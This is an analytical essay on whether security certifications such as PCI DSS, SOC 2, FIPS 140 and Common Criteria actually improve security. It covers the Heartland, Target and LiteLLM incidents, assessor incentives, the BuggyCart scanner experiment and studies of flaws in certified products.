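Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant processors in March 2009. Visa's investigation reportedly found eight violations of the standard. iTnews' *Trustwave sued for $40m over Heartland PCI-DSS checks* lists Visa's criticisms as the lack of a firewall, default passwords, insecure systems and applications, poorly protected user data and no monitoring of network access. These closely follow the standard's headings and may mean that Heartland failed some of the requirements under each one, since it would be surprising if a processor of that size had no firewall at all.

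*Heartland's annual report to SEC reveals more investigations* (2009) reproduces a passage in which Heartland told investors that Visa intended to fine the banks that sponsored the company's access to the card networks. Visa also planned to put Heartland on probation for two years after its recertification, with possible disconnection from the network. By 13 March 2009, Digital Transactions counted 16 class actions by consumers and four by financial institutions that had issued cards. Heartland settled with Visa for $60 million in 2010. Heartland Payment Systems reported pre-tax charges of $128.9 million for 2009 from the intrusion, which turned the previous year's profit of $41.8 million into a loss of about $51 million.

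Trustwave faced its own lawsuit years later, when two insurers tried to recover from the assessor what they had paid Heartland under its policies. Lexington had paid $20 million and Beazley $10 million. In MSSP Alert's *Trustwave Says Security Breach Lawsuit Is Without Merit*, Trustwave said that the insurers had waited too long and that its contract made clear that an assessment did not guarantee what they claimed. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Wallace considered three motions for summary judgment together. The broadest was Trustwave's request to dispose of everything that remained in the case.

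Carr blamed the assessments more than the standard. In an interview quoted in SAP Blogs' *We all have lessons to learn from the Heartland data breach* (2009), he said that "PCI compliance doesn't mean secure" and that his company had not understood the limits of the process. He called the standard "fine", a sensible minimum, and thought the deeper problem was a payment system that relied on exposed magnetic stripes and valuable card numbers.

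### Target

John Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, told a Senate committee that Trustwave completed Target's last assessment and certified the company on 20 September 2013 (Mulligan (2014), in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*). The intruders entered Target's network 53 days later.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack. The committee's majority staff worked from press reports and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some details are uncertain.

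| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| September or earlier | Attackers e-mail malware to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor, and steal its login for Target's network |
| 20 September | Trustwave certifies Target |
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network |
| 15–28 November | They test malware on a small number of cash registers |
| 30 November | Most registers carry the malware; attackers install software to send out the data, and Target's detection system raises urgent alerts |
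| 2 December | Stolen data starts to leave the network; more alerts follow |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department warns Target |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malware |
| 19 December | Target tells the public |

Fazio used its login for billing, contracts and project management. Nobody has explained publicly how the attackers got from there to the registers, but they may have used a management program's default account. Their malware on the registers read each card's details from memory just before the register encrypted them. It collected details of up to 40 million card accounts. The attackers also took names and contact details for up to 70 million people.

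The Senate staff matched several steps in the attack to requirements in the version of PCI DSS then in force. The standard required two-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, for remote access to payment networks, but a former Target manager said the company rarely asked this of minor contractors. It also required firms to change or remove default accounts and to monitor critical files for changes. None of these points is quite conclusive. The billing system that Fazio used was not technically part of the payment network, so the rule on remote access may not have applied to it, and the attackers' use of a default account was only a theory.

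Stronger evidence comes from a test of Target's networks that the company hired Verizon to run within days of the breach. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained the confidential results. Once inside the network, Verizon's testers found nothing to stop them from reaching every cash register in every Target store. PCI DSS does not require a firm to divide its network, but if a contractor's billing portal can reach the registers, the portal belongs in the scope of the assessment. Unless the network had changed a great deal since September, either Trustwave had accepted too small a scope or it had missed how open the network was.

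The response to the alarms was a different kind of failure. Target had bought a good detection system and it worked, but staff did not act on its alerts and had not let it delete the malware automatically. An assessment in September could have confirmed that the system was installed and switched on, but could hardly have predicted how staff would respond to an alert in late November.

Target wrote in its *Form 10-Q* (2014), a quarterly report to investors, that the card networks' forensic investigator had claimed the company was not compliant with PCI DSS at the time of the breach. Target did not name the requirements it had allegedly failed to meet. It had already told investors in its annual report that it expected this claim, according to the Star Tribune's *Target expects challenge from card companies over data breach*.

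By November 2014, three of the four big card networks had demanded money from Target, and the company faced more than 100 lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* puts Target's reported costs up to then at $248 million. Target settled with state attorneys general in 2017.

Two banks, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank, sued Trustwave along with Target in March 2014. Digital Transactions called this a rare attempt to hold a provider of PCI services liable. Trustwave's chief executive replied, in a letter quoted by SC Magazine, that Target had not outsourced its security to Trustwave and that Trustwave did not monitor Target's network. Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave* reported that both banks withdrew about a week after filing, without giving a reason. They kept the right to sue again.

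### How many firms stay compliant between assessments

Heartland and Target could be unlucky exceptions. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* has the best-known figures on how many firms keep every requirement in place. The figures are based on interim assessments, which take place several months before the official yearly one and catch firms that have let a requirement lapse. Nearly all the firms assessed had passed before.

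| Year | Firms with every requirement in place | Average share of requirements not in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Between 2019 and 2023, the share of fully compliant firms (first column) fell by about half, but the average firm came closer to full compliance (second column). A firm that misses even one of several hundred requirements does not count as fully compliant. Even if a firm had a 99.5% chance of passing each of the 417 test procedures, independently of the others, it would have only about a 12% chance of passing them all.

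But some of the lapses were serious. In 2023, 38.5% of the firms fell short on regular vulnerability scans, and about a quarter on installing security patches. An attacker can exploit a missing patch much more easily than an incomplete policy document, although either is enough to keep a firm out of the first column.

The sample is small and not random. Six assessment companies, including Verizon, contributed anonymous reports on their own clients, and Verizon kept those that met its quality standards. Verizon does not know what share of the world's assessments this covers and does not claim that the results are representative. It does not state the number of reports for each year, but this can be estimated roughly from the percentages. For 2023, the shares of firms that fully met the whole standard and each of its twelve groups of requirements fit a total of 63 firms, of which nine met everything.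 The shares for single requirements, such as regular scans, fit a total of 65. For 2022, the share that met everything fits 11 firms out of 34. With so few firms, this share can jump from year to year even if little has changed. Verizon considers the 2021 data too thin to rely on and suggests that preparing for a new version of the standard distracted firms in 2023.

Verizon also has a commercial interest in alarming figures, because it sells PCI consulting and assessments. *Protect payment card data and your business* (2024), a leaflet summarising the report, says Verizon has sold these services since 2002 and invites readers to contact a sales representative. *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) announced Verizon's 27.9% figure for 2019 under a headline that treats every firm with a lapse as insecure and generalises from a sample of assessors' clients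 to organisations worldwide. The underlying data are more useful than the headline, partly because Verizon's competitors supplied some of them.

### The claim that no compliant firm has suffered a breach

In March 2009, days after Visa had struck Heartland off its list, Visa's head of enterprise risk, Ellen Richey, said that no breached firm had yet turned out to be compliant at the time of its breach. Verizon made the same claim in its 2015 report on PCI compliance about the firms that its own forensic team had investigated over ten years. The industry uses this record to defend the standard, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

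1. A firm is compliant only while every applicable requirement is in place.
2. After every breach, investigators have found at least one requirement that was not in place.
3. None of the breached firms was therefore compliant at the time.
4. A firm that stays compliant is therefore very unlikely to suffer a breach.

The first premise is true by definition, because PCI DSS requires firms to comply in full all year. The second is a factual claim, and outsiders have to take much of it on trust because firms and card brands rarely publish forensic reports. If both premises are true, the third statement follows.

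The fourth does not. Supporting it requires knowing how often investigators would find a lapse in firms that nobody had attacked. Verizon's interim assessments suggest that they would very often, since about 86% of firms in the 2023 sample had at least one. If compliance made no difference to the risk of a breach, and investigators searched no harder than ordinary assessors, they would find lapses in all of a group of ten breached firms about 21% of the time. With the 2016 figures, when only 45% of firms had a lapse, the chance would be about one in 3,000, and finding lapses in all ten would be strong evidence for the standard.

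But investigators search harder than assessors. They have weeks to spend on one incident and can work backwards from where the attacker went. Carr's investigators found a flaw that several yearly assessments had missed. Interim assessments therefore probably give too low a lapse rate for comparison, which weakens the argument further.

The claim that compliant firms are not breached is also hard to refute. An investigator would have to examine a firm that had just lost its card data and conclude that it had met every one of several hundred requirements. Some of these are broad, such as addressing common coding flaws, restricting access to those who need it and reviewing logs. If somebody has stolen millions of card numbers through a web form, the investigator may treat the theft itself as proof that the code was bad, the access too wide and the log review inadequate. That reasoning makes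 it true by definition that no compliant firm can be breached, so the claim no longer contains any information about how well the standard works.

Target read its contracts to mean that the card networks could recover their losses only if a court found that the company had been non-compliant in a way that contributed to the breach. The investigator's opinion on compliance was therefore also evidence in a dispute over many millions of dollars, and the investigator was working for the networks, which had a financial interest in a finding of non-compliance.

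Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that investigators name particular lapses, often real and dangerous ones, rather than simply pointing at the stolen data. The flaw in Heartland's web form, for example, existed before the attack and was the way in. The standard had a specific rule against it, and a competent tester could have found it without knowing about the intruders. A finding like that rests on much more than hindsight. The claim could also be refuted in principle. An attacker might use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched, and steal the data before any reasonable monitoring could react. An honest investigator could then report that the firm had done everything the standard required.

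The public evidence on Target is weaker. An open network and an unused alarm system clearly contributed to the breach, but the Senate staff could only suggest which written requirements these violated.

PCI DSS's encryption rules did not cover the last step of either theft. Heartland's intruders copied card data as it moved inside the company's own network, and Target's copied it from the registers' memory. The standard required encryption for stored card data and for data crossing public networks, so a firm could have followed those rules fully and still exposed the data to anyone who got that far. Carr drew this conclusion after the Heartland breach and campaigned for encrypting card data all the way from the merchant's terminal.

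Trustwave had certified Heartland and Target within months of the thefts. If the industry is right that neither firm was compliant, the standard may still be sound, but a passed assessment is poor evidence that a firm meets it. Customers, banks and insurers have nothing better to go on before a breach. Heartland's certificate appears to have been wrong on the day Trustwave issued it. Target's open network probably predated the assessment, but the decision to ignore the alarms came later.

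### What version 4 changed

The PCI Council published version 4.0 of the standard in March 2022, and this version replaced 3.2.1 in March 2024. Version 4.0.1, which made slight corrections, has been the only valid version since the end of 2024. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to meet many of the new requirements.

One of the Council's stated aims was to make security a continuous process. A firm must now name the people responsible for each group of requirements, confirm its own scope at least once a year and after any significant change, and use automated tools to review its logs. It must also notice quickly when an important control, such as a firewall or antivirus product, stops working. Previously, only service providers had to do this.

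Other new rules deal with attacks on web shops. A payment page typically loads small programs, or scripts, from other companies for advertising, chat or analytics, and any of these scripts could copy what the customer types. Verizon's report includes the example of a 2018 attack that used a malicious script on an airline's website to capture data from 380,000 transactions. Firms must now list the scripts on their payment pages, authorise each one and check the pages regularly for tampering.

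Version 4 also lets a firm meet many requirements in its own way, if it achieves the stated objective and its assessor can devise a test for the alternative. This shifts the assessment slightly from checking that a control exists to checking that it works. Verizon had complained that many firms took a "fire and forget" approach to the old version, installing controls without checking afterwards whether they worked.

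A thorough yearly review of scope might have led Heartland to find the connection between its two networks. It is less clear that the new rules would have helped Target, because its automated alarms worked. No version of the standard can make a security team respond correctly to an alert, although an assessor can ask to see how the team handled earlier ones. Assessments are also still yearly, so a firm can pass in September and be vulnerable in November.

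In 2024, Verizon considered it too early to tell whether version 4 had helped. All its figures up to 2023 come from assessments under version 3 or its revisions. Later figures will not be directly comparable, because version 4 has more requirements and so gives firms more ways to miss one. The average share of requirements that firms miss, and the share of firms with serious lapses such as missing patches, would be better measures of whether continuous compliance has become more common.

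## Who chooses and pays the assessor

In all three regimes, firms and vendors can usually choose their assessors, as Heartland and Target could. Critics often blame this arrangement for bad certificates, and NIST acknowledged the conflict of interest to the DUHK researchers.

If every restaurant in a town hired its own hygiene inspector, a restaurant that disliked its report could hire a different inspector the next year. Diners would see only a sticker in the window, which would look the same whether the inspector spent a day in the kitchen or ten minutes. Diners, not the inspector, would fall ill if an inspection missed bad fish. Standards could slip even if every inspector were honest, because the slow and fussy ones would lose customers.

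For security certificates, the argument has three steps:

1. The certified party picks and pays the assessor, so an assessor who finds fewer problems wins business.
2. Buyers see the certificate but not the work behind it, so a firm gains little by paying for a thorough assessor.
3. When an attacker exploits a flaw that the assessor missed, other people bear much of the loss.

If all three are true, competition should push assessors towards doing less. The evidence is better for some steps than for others.

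### What the Ware Report recommended

In 1970 a task force under Willis Ware advised the US Defense Department on protecting classified information in shared computers. Its report, known as the Ware Report, led to the first American evaluation criteria, which influenced FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) compares the report's advice with what the payment industry later did.

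The task force wanted the inspectors to act for the "Responsible Authority", the head of the agency that had to keep the system secure. This official would also decide how long and how widely to test, so the person with the most to lose from a careless inspection would control it. Under the first criteria, the National Security Agency did the evaluations itself. FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria moved evaluation to commercial laboratories that the vendor selects and pays. Murdoch and colleagues accept that the change had good economic reasons, but think governments should keep reconsidering it.

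The task force also proposed three kinds of certification. The first covers a product's design, the second covers each installation, including the staff and procedures around it, and the third repeats the examination from time to time. FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria certify only designs. An installation check would have had a good chance of catching the Taiwanese identity cards that the ministry issued in the wrong mode.

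A vendor that pays for an evaluation also decides which parts of its product to submit. The task force had warned against letting uncertified parts into a system that handles sensitive information. Murdoch and colleagues illustrate the danger with the IBM 4758, a hardware security module that banks used. Its hardware had a FIPS 140 certificate at Level 4, the highest, and used tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors to guard against intruders. But the evaluation left out the IBM software that controlled what users could do with the keys.

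That software relied on triple-DES, which encrypts with one 56-bit key, A, decrypts with a second, B, and encrypts again with A:

```
C = E_A( D_B( E_A(P) ) )
```

If A and B are equal, the middle step cancels the first and leaves ordinary DES, which is weak enough to break by trying every key. The module allowed this to support older equipment. An attacker could have the module generate two of these weak keys and find both by brute force, which took two days in 2001. The software did not bind the two halves of a key together, so the attacker could then build a new key with A from one weak key and B from the other. The module treated this as a full-strength key and would export its other keys encrypted under it. The attack took two searches of 2⁵⁶ keys instead of one of 2¹¹².

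### A card terminal with room for a bug

Customers in shops type their PINs into terminals called PIN entry devices. A Common Criteria protection profile requires these devices to detect a tapping device with high probability or to respond in a way that protects the PIN. Murdoch and his colleagues at Cambridge tested several terminals on the market and found that criminals could tap them.

The Ingenico i3300 had a compartment at the back large enough for a tapping device. An attacker only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. The attacker could then copy the card's magnetic stripe and withdraw money from any cash machine that did not read chips. Criminals were attacking the i3300 in a similar way before the researchers published their work.

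The i3300 was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had evaluated it and were refused the certification report, though both should have been public. It later emerged that a licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. APACS, the British banks' trade association, ran its own scheme and called the devices it approved "Common Criteria evaluated" rather than "certified". GCHQ, the government agency responsible for Common Criteria in Britain, seemed to the researchers to have no interest in stopping this use of the name.

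The i3300 is therefore weaker evidence against the Common Criteria than it first appears, because the regime's main safeguard against a lenient laboratory was missing. It is better evidence for the second and third steps of the incentive argument. Shops and their customers could not find out which laboratory had evaluated the device, or how thoroughly it had examined the device. When customers disputed a payment, some banks accused them of lying or of being careless with the PIN. Banks asked courts to rely on the system's certification, yet frequently withheld the reports that would have shown its limits. Murdoch also helps fraud victims, so he probably sees a larger share of the cases in which banks refused to pay than of those they settled.

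The company being assessed can bear losses from a breach too. Heartland, a large payment processor, paid heavily for its own breach, so it had good reason to want a thorough assessment. The third step therefore describes the assessor's position better than a large processor's.

### An online shop with 35 deliberate flaws

The most direct evidence on assessors comes from an experiment with PCI scanning companies. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) describes BuggyCart, an online shop the researchers built from popular open-source software. It had customer accounts, a shopping cart and a dummy payment service, and they could switch 35 security flaws on or off.

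An outside scanner could in principle detect 29 of these flaws, and the PCI Council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six companies as ordinary customers. Four were on the Council's approved list, and the other two sold PCI scans without being on it. Each company first scanned the shop with every flaw switched on. The researchers then fixed only what the company demanded and had the shop scanned again until it passed.

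| Scanner | Price | On the Council's list | Flaws found in first scan (of 29) | Must-fix flaws left when the shop passed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 22 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 16 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 13 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 16 |

The last column is a tally of the detailed results, excluding a firewall test that Rahaman and colleagues do not count consistently. Their own totals, which include flaws that a merchant may leave unfixed, range from 7 for Scanner 2 to 25 for Scanner 3.

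All six companies passed a shop with serious flaws. None noticed that customers' logins travelled over an unencrypted connection or found either of the two SQL injection flaws, the kind of mistake that let the intruders into Heartland. They also missed that the shop set no limit on password guesses and had a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker plant a program in a page that other people visit. Only Scanner 2 noticed that the shop loaded scripts from other websites without checking them for tampering.

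These misses do not show that the companies were lenient with a client, because such flaws are difficult to find automatically from outside. The PCI scanners sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests each, many of them attempts to find these flaws. The researchers also ran four general website scanners, which issue no certificates, so leniency toward a client cannot explain what they missed. One detected the unencrypted logins and another found one of the two SQL injection flaws, but they missed nearly everything else that the PCI scanners had missed.

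Leniency is a more plausible explanation when the companies found a flaw but did not make the shop fix it. All six saw that the shop's database was open to the internet. The Council's guidelines treat this as an automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 insisted on a fix, and the others rated it minor. Scanners 1, 4 and 6 also passed the shop after seeing that its encryption certificate belonged to a different domain name. These companies may have misjudged how serious the flaws were or misread the guidelines, but they had the information they needed to fail the shop.

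A strict scanner makes more work for its customers. Scanner 2 required 21 fixes, while Scanner 4 required ten and charged less than a quarter of the price. Scanner 2 also mistook the shop's currency menu for an SQL injection flaw, and the researchers had to rewrite working code to pass. A merchant who only wants the certificate therefore has good reason to prefer Scanner 4, though the experiment does not show how many merchants choose that way.

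A merchant who wanted a thorough scan could not have relied on the price either. Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's infrastructure and gave the same results at a sixth of the price. The cheapest approved company, at $250, left fewer must-fix flaws than the most expensive. The researchers had to keep the companies anonymous, partly because some of them forbid customers to publish test results. This evidence supports the second step well, even with so few companies.

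The remaining six of the 35 flaws concerned stored data, and the scanners were never required to find them:

- the shop kept the cards' security codes
- it stored full card numbers unencrypted
- when it did encrypt them, it used a key written into the program
- it displayed the full number in each customer's order history
- it stored customers' passwords in a form that is easy to crack
- it stored administrators' passwords as plain text

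An outside scan cannot inspect a database's contents, so PCI DSS leaves that check to on-site assessors or, at most small shops, to the merchant's own questionnaire answers. Even a perfect scanner could still have passed the shop, although a thief who got into its database would have found everything needed to use the cards.

The researchers then tested real shops. Since attacking live websites would have been wrong, they wrote a gentler tool that checked for 17 of the flaws with as few requests as possible. In May 2019 they ran it on 1,203 websites that took card payments. It found at least one must-fix flaw on 1,031 of them, or 86%, and two or more on 520. Fourteen per cent sent sensitive information over unencrypted connections, and 59 sites had a database port open to the internet. The tool seems to have been accurate, as the researchers found only one false alarm in a random sample of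 100 sites.

The 86% figure depends heavily on one test. On 63% of the sites, the tool found external scripts with no check for tampering, a flaw that only one of the six PCI companies had reported on BuggyCart. Without that test, at least 43% of the sites would still have failed because they had a second must-fix flaw. Rahaman and colleagues assume that these shops had passed their scans, because banks require it, but could not confirm this. Some shops may never have sent their bank a valid report, in which case the fault would lie with the bank's checks rather than a scanner.

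### The allegations against Delve

A dispute in 2026 raised the same questions about SOC 2, a scheme outside the three regimes. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security and, in some cases, related matters such as privacy. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a Type II report confirms that specific controls operated effectively during a set period and was never meant to guarantee security. The service company hires the accountant and shows the report to its customers.

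Delve sells software that prepares companies for such audits. It quickly reached a $300 million valuation with backing from Y Combinator, a start-up investor, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). On 19 March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients, accused the company of faking compliance. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) bases the accusation on a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' draft reports.

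The author counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. The 259 Type II reports all contained the same reasons why the auditor could not test four of the controls, such as that there had been no significant staff changes during the period. The same word was also missing from the conclusion about security incidents in all 259 ("because there no security incidents reported"). Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied a description of its business.

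DeepDelver also alleges that the platform offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that the auditors signed whatever Delve sent them.

Delve denies this. In a reply on 20 March, reported by TechInformed, Delve said that it does not carry out audits, that independent licensed auditors issue every final report, and that clients can bring their own auditor. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve describes the supposedly faked evidence as standard templates. In a later statement quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026), the company wrote, "We have never signed an audit report", and blamed a targeted cyberattack and the misrepresentation of its internal data.

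Some facts do not depend on either side's account. Y Combinator dropped Delve, as The Tech reported. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the clients that announced they were moving to competitors. Delve also offered its customers free new audits and penetration tests. None of this proves that the reports were false, since investors and customers may leave just to avoid the publicity.

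Templates can explain much of the similarity. Auditors reuse wording, and two companies with the same software may well have the same controls. Identical findings of fact are harder to explain. Even if each client had a 99% chance of getting through its audit period without a significant staff change, the chance that all 259 did so would be only about 7%. Most likely, somebody filled in these conclusions in advance.

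But the leaked files were drafts, so they don't show whether the auditors checked the evidence and corrected the text before signing. The auditors' working papers could show this, because they should record who tested each control and when.

If the allegations are true, the incentives were worse than in the BuggyCart experiment, because one company prepared the evidence, wrote the conclusions and brought in the auditor. DeepDelver says Delve's salespeople promised that a client would need about ten hours of work, and cut the price from $15,000 to $6,000 when a competitor was mentioned. DeepDelver also says that many large customers never opened the resulting report, but that others asked to see the penetration test and risk assessment behind it. DeepDelver's employer lost several deals because it could not produce them. Buyers who ask can therefore sometimes see more than the certificate.

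Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, suggests that buyers check what a report covers, who the auditor was and whether the findings are plausible. It says that practices like those alleged are probably not the norm, but that there is no way to tell how common they are.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Five days after the accusations appeared, attackers compromised LiteLLM, one of Delve's clients. LiteLLM is a widely used program that lets developers reach more than 100 AI models through one interface. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the public store for Python software, on 24 March 2026. Once installed, they searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and keys, and sent these to the attackers. PyPI blocked the files after about 40 minutes.

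The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran whenever it prepared a release. Intruders, possibly the same ones, had published malicious versions of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's release system wasn't set to fetch a specific version of Trivy that somebody had checked. It also kept long-lived publishing credentials where other programs could read them. With stolen credentials, the attackers could upload their own files to PyPI without touching LiteLLM's source code.

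LiteLLM's website advertised certification to SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that the company had used Delve to obtain both. The attack does not prove that the certificates were false, despite its timing.

The attack does not prove that the company's controls were dishonest. A SOC 2 report covers particular controls during a past period, and a company can have honest controls over its suppliers' software and still install a bad update from one of them. The attack was also part of a wider campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links it to attacks on Trivy itself, the security company Checkmarx and the software package Telnyx. Intruders who spread through a popular tool will reach companies regardless of how good their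 paperwork is.

The weaknesses in the release system are more relevant, because an auditor who looked closely at how LiteLLM published its software might have objected to the exposed credentials, if the audit covered releases. But showing that a certificate was false would require finding a statement in the report that was untrue at the time. LiteLLM announced on 30 March that it would seek both certifications again, using Delve's competitor Vanta and independent auditors. This was sensible whether or not the first reports were accurate, since customers could no longer rely on them.

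### What could keep assessors honest

Assessors already face some pressure to be strict. Laboratories need accreditation and can lose it. In 2012, though, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained to them about losing business. The PCI Council appears more active. It told Rahaman and colleagues that it routinely warns scanning companies or removes them from its list after feedback from their customers. But merchants have much more reason to complain about a company that made them investigate a nonexistent flaw than about one that passed them too easily.

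A company must also pass a test on a website with known flaws before it can join the Council's list. The four approved companies had presumably passed this test but still performed badly on BuggyCart. A scanning company may tune its product to flaws it expects in the test, and the Council told the researchers that it keeps changing the test for this reason.

Government co-signature should help most against assessors who skip work. NIST and the national Common Criteria schemes see reports from every laboratory, so their reviewers have a good chance of noticing when hundreds of products receive the same conclusions with the same missing word. Outsiders found that pattern in the Delve drafts with a simple text search. The British card terminals had no such review, and no public authority countersigns each SOC 2 or PCI DSS report.

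But reviewers who mostly read reports will miss whatever the laboratory missed. Both governments had approved the FIPS 140 certificates for ScreenOS and for the Fortinet product that used a fixed key.

An assessor's reputation suffers only if somebody discovers the bad work. DeepDelver's employer chose Delve largely because well-known start-ups had chosen it, and clients began to leave only after a leak. Publishing reports would let buyers and researchers judge assessors earlier. The DUHK researchers could identify doubtful products because vendors' security policies were public, whereas PCI and SOC 2 reports normally are not. But a full report may contain network diagrams and other details that would help an attacker.

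Liability could make an assessor pay for carelessness, but the known lawsuits against PCI assessors offer little evidence that it does. Strict liability might also drive careful assessors out of the market, since even they will miss some flaws and a single breach can cost far more than they earn from an audit.

Random re-testing addresses the incentives most directly, because the assessor cannot know which clients somebody else will check. Suppose a lenient company has 100 clients and the Council orders a second, stricter scan for five of them. If each scan has an even chance of exposing a flaw that the company should have caught, the Council has about a 97% chance of catching the company at least once. The Council could also have scanning companies assess shops like BuggyCart without telling the companies that they are being tested. The researchers paid $1,198 in total for the six services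 in their experiment, two of which were free trials.

This works well for scans because they are cheap and quick to repeat. Evaluating a smart card again could take months of expert work, so an authority could do it for only a few products. A second evaluation would also do little against a flaw like EUCLEAK, because another laboratory might have made the same mistake in good faith. For products whose certificates outsiders have to rely on, Murdoch and colleagues suggest partly returning to the Ware Report's approach and no longer letting manufacturers freely choose the laboratory and level. The vendor could still pay, as long as someone else chose the assessor.

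## Whether certified products and firms are more secure

The failures described so far, from the FortiOS firewalls to Heartland, all involve certified products or firms. They show that certification does not guarantee security, but not whether it improves security. Judging that would also require knowing how often similar uncertified products and firms fail, and how many flaws vendors had to fix before certification.

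### What a comparison group adds

Suppose 1,000 firms hold a certificate and 50 of them suffer a breach in a year. Another 1,000 firms have no certificate, and 100 of them suffer a breach. A critic who collects breaches at certified firms will find 50 examples, even though certified firms had half the breach rate of uncertified firms. Verizon's record of breached firms, none of them compliant, is similarly incomplete because it leaves out firms that had no breach.

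It is tempting to conclude that certification prevented 50 breaches. But firms usually decide for themselves whether to seek a certificate, and those that do may have been safer already. Imagine that careful firms have a 2% chance of a breach each year and careless firms a 12% chance, with or without a certificate. Careful firms find the requirements easier to meet, so more of them apply:

| | Careful firms | Careful firms breached | Careless firms | Careless firms breached | Total breached |
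|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 700 | 14 | 300 | 36 | 50 |
| Uncertified | 200 | 4 | 800 | 96 | 100 |

The totals are the same as before, but here the certificate prevented nothing. A customer could still halve the risk by choosing a certified supplier. But if a government made all 800 careless uncertified firms get certified, it would gain nothing, and the certificate would no longer help customers choose.

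Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose the firms with the most valuable data have to be certified, and certification cuts their yearly risk of a breach from 20% to 10%. If the uncertified firms have little worth stealing and also face a 10% risk, the two groups will look equally secure. A comparison of firms under PCI DSS with firms that handle no card data could easily miss a benefit for this reason.

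### Flaws that laboratories found during testing

The flaws that FIPS 140 laboratories catch normally go unpublished, but NIST has occasionally released totals. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reported that, according to Annabelle Lee, then director of the validation programme, 80 of 164 submitted modules had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management, and 88 of 332 algorithms had security flaws. NIST's 2011 handout *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* reported that 61% of modules had security flaws and that vendors had corrected them during testing.

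These figures measure flaws, not breaches. Unlike most other evidence, they compare each module with an earlier version of itself, so the comparison does not depend on whether careful vendors are more likely to apply for certification.

NIST claimed that, without its programme, federal buyers would more likely than not have ended up with faulty cryptography. This assumes that vendors would have sold the flawed versions unchanged if no laboratory had tested them, which is hard to know. Some vendors would probably have found the mistakes through their own tests, and vendors may test less when they expect a laboratory to check their work. The claim also assumes that buyers were equally likely to choose any module, although a few popular ones may account for most purchases.

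Neither set of figures shows how serious the flaws were. For example, the self-test bug that held up OpenSSL's security fix in 2007 was harmless but still counted against the module. The 2011 percentage came from the laboratories, which have an interest in appearing useful, and NIST was promoting its own programme. Still, about half the modules in 2002 had a flaw in an area that is very important for security, and it is hard to believe that vendors would have caught them all themselves. This is the best evidence that FIPS 140 testing removes flaws, though it does not show how many the laboratories missed.

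The rise from 49% to 61% does not necessarily mean that vendors became more careless. FIPS 140-2 had replaced FIPS 140-1, and the number of companies with validated products had grown from about 60 to more than 350, so many must have been new to the process.

### Known flaws in Common Criteria products

For Common Criteria, the largest study is by Matyas, Svenda and their colleagues in the sec-certs project. They wrote a program to match 5,356 certificates against the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws, by vendor, product name and version number. Two of the researchers checked the program's matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

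The program found at least one known flaw for 362 certificates, or about 7%. The true share is probably higher, because only 13% of the certificates matched any product in the database. Roughly half of the products it matched had a known flaw. That figure may be too high for certified products in general, since a product often enters the database only after somebody reports a flaw in it.

The program found only two distinct flaws in smart cards, ROCA and a weakness in the chip of Google's Titan security key. Smart card makers rarely report flaws in the public database, so the researchers excluded smart cards from the rest of the analysis, even though these products usually have the highest assurance levels.

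Among the remaining products, the researchers tested whether those evaluated more strictly had fewer or less severe flaws. They counted only flaws that became public while the product's certificate was valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if one measure ranks the products in exactly the reverse order of the other, and 0 if the two measures show no tendency to rise or fall together.

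| Assurance requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
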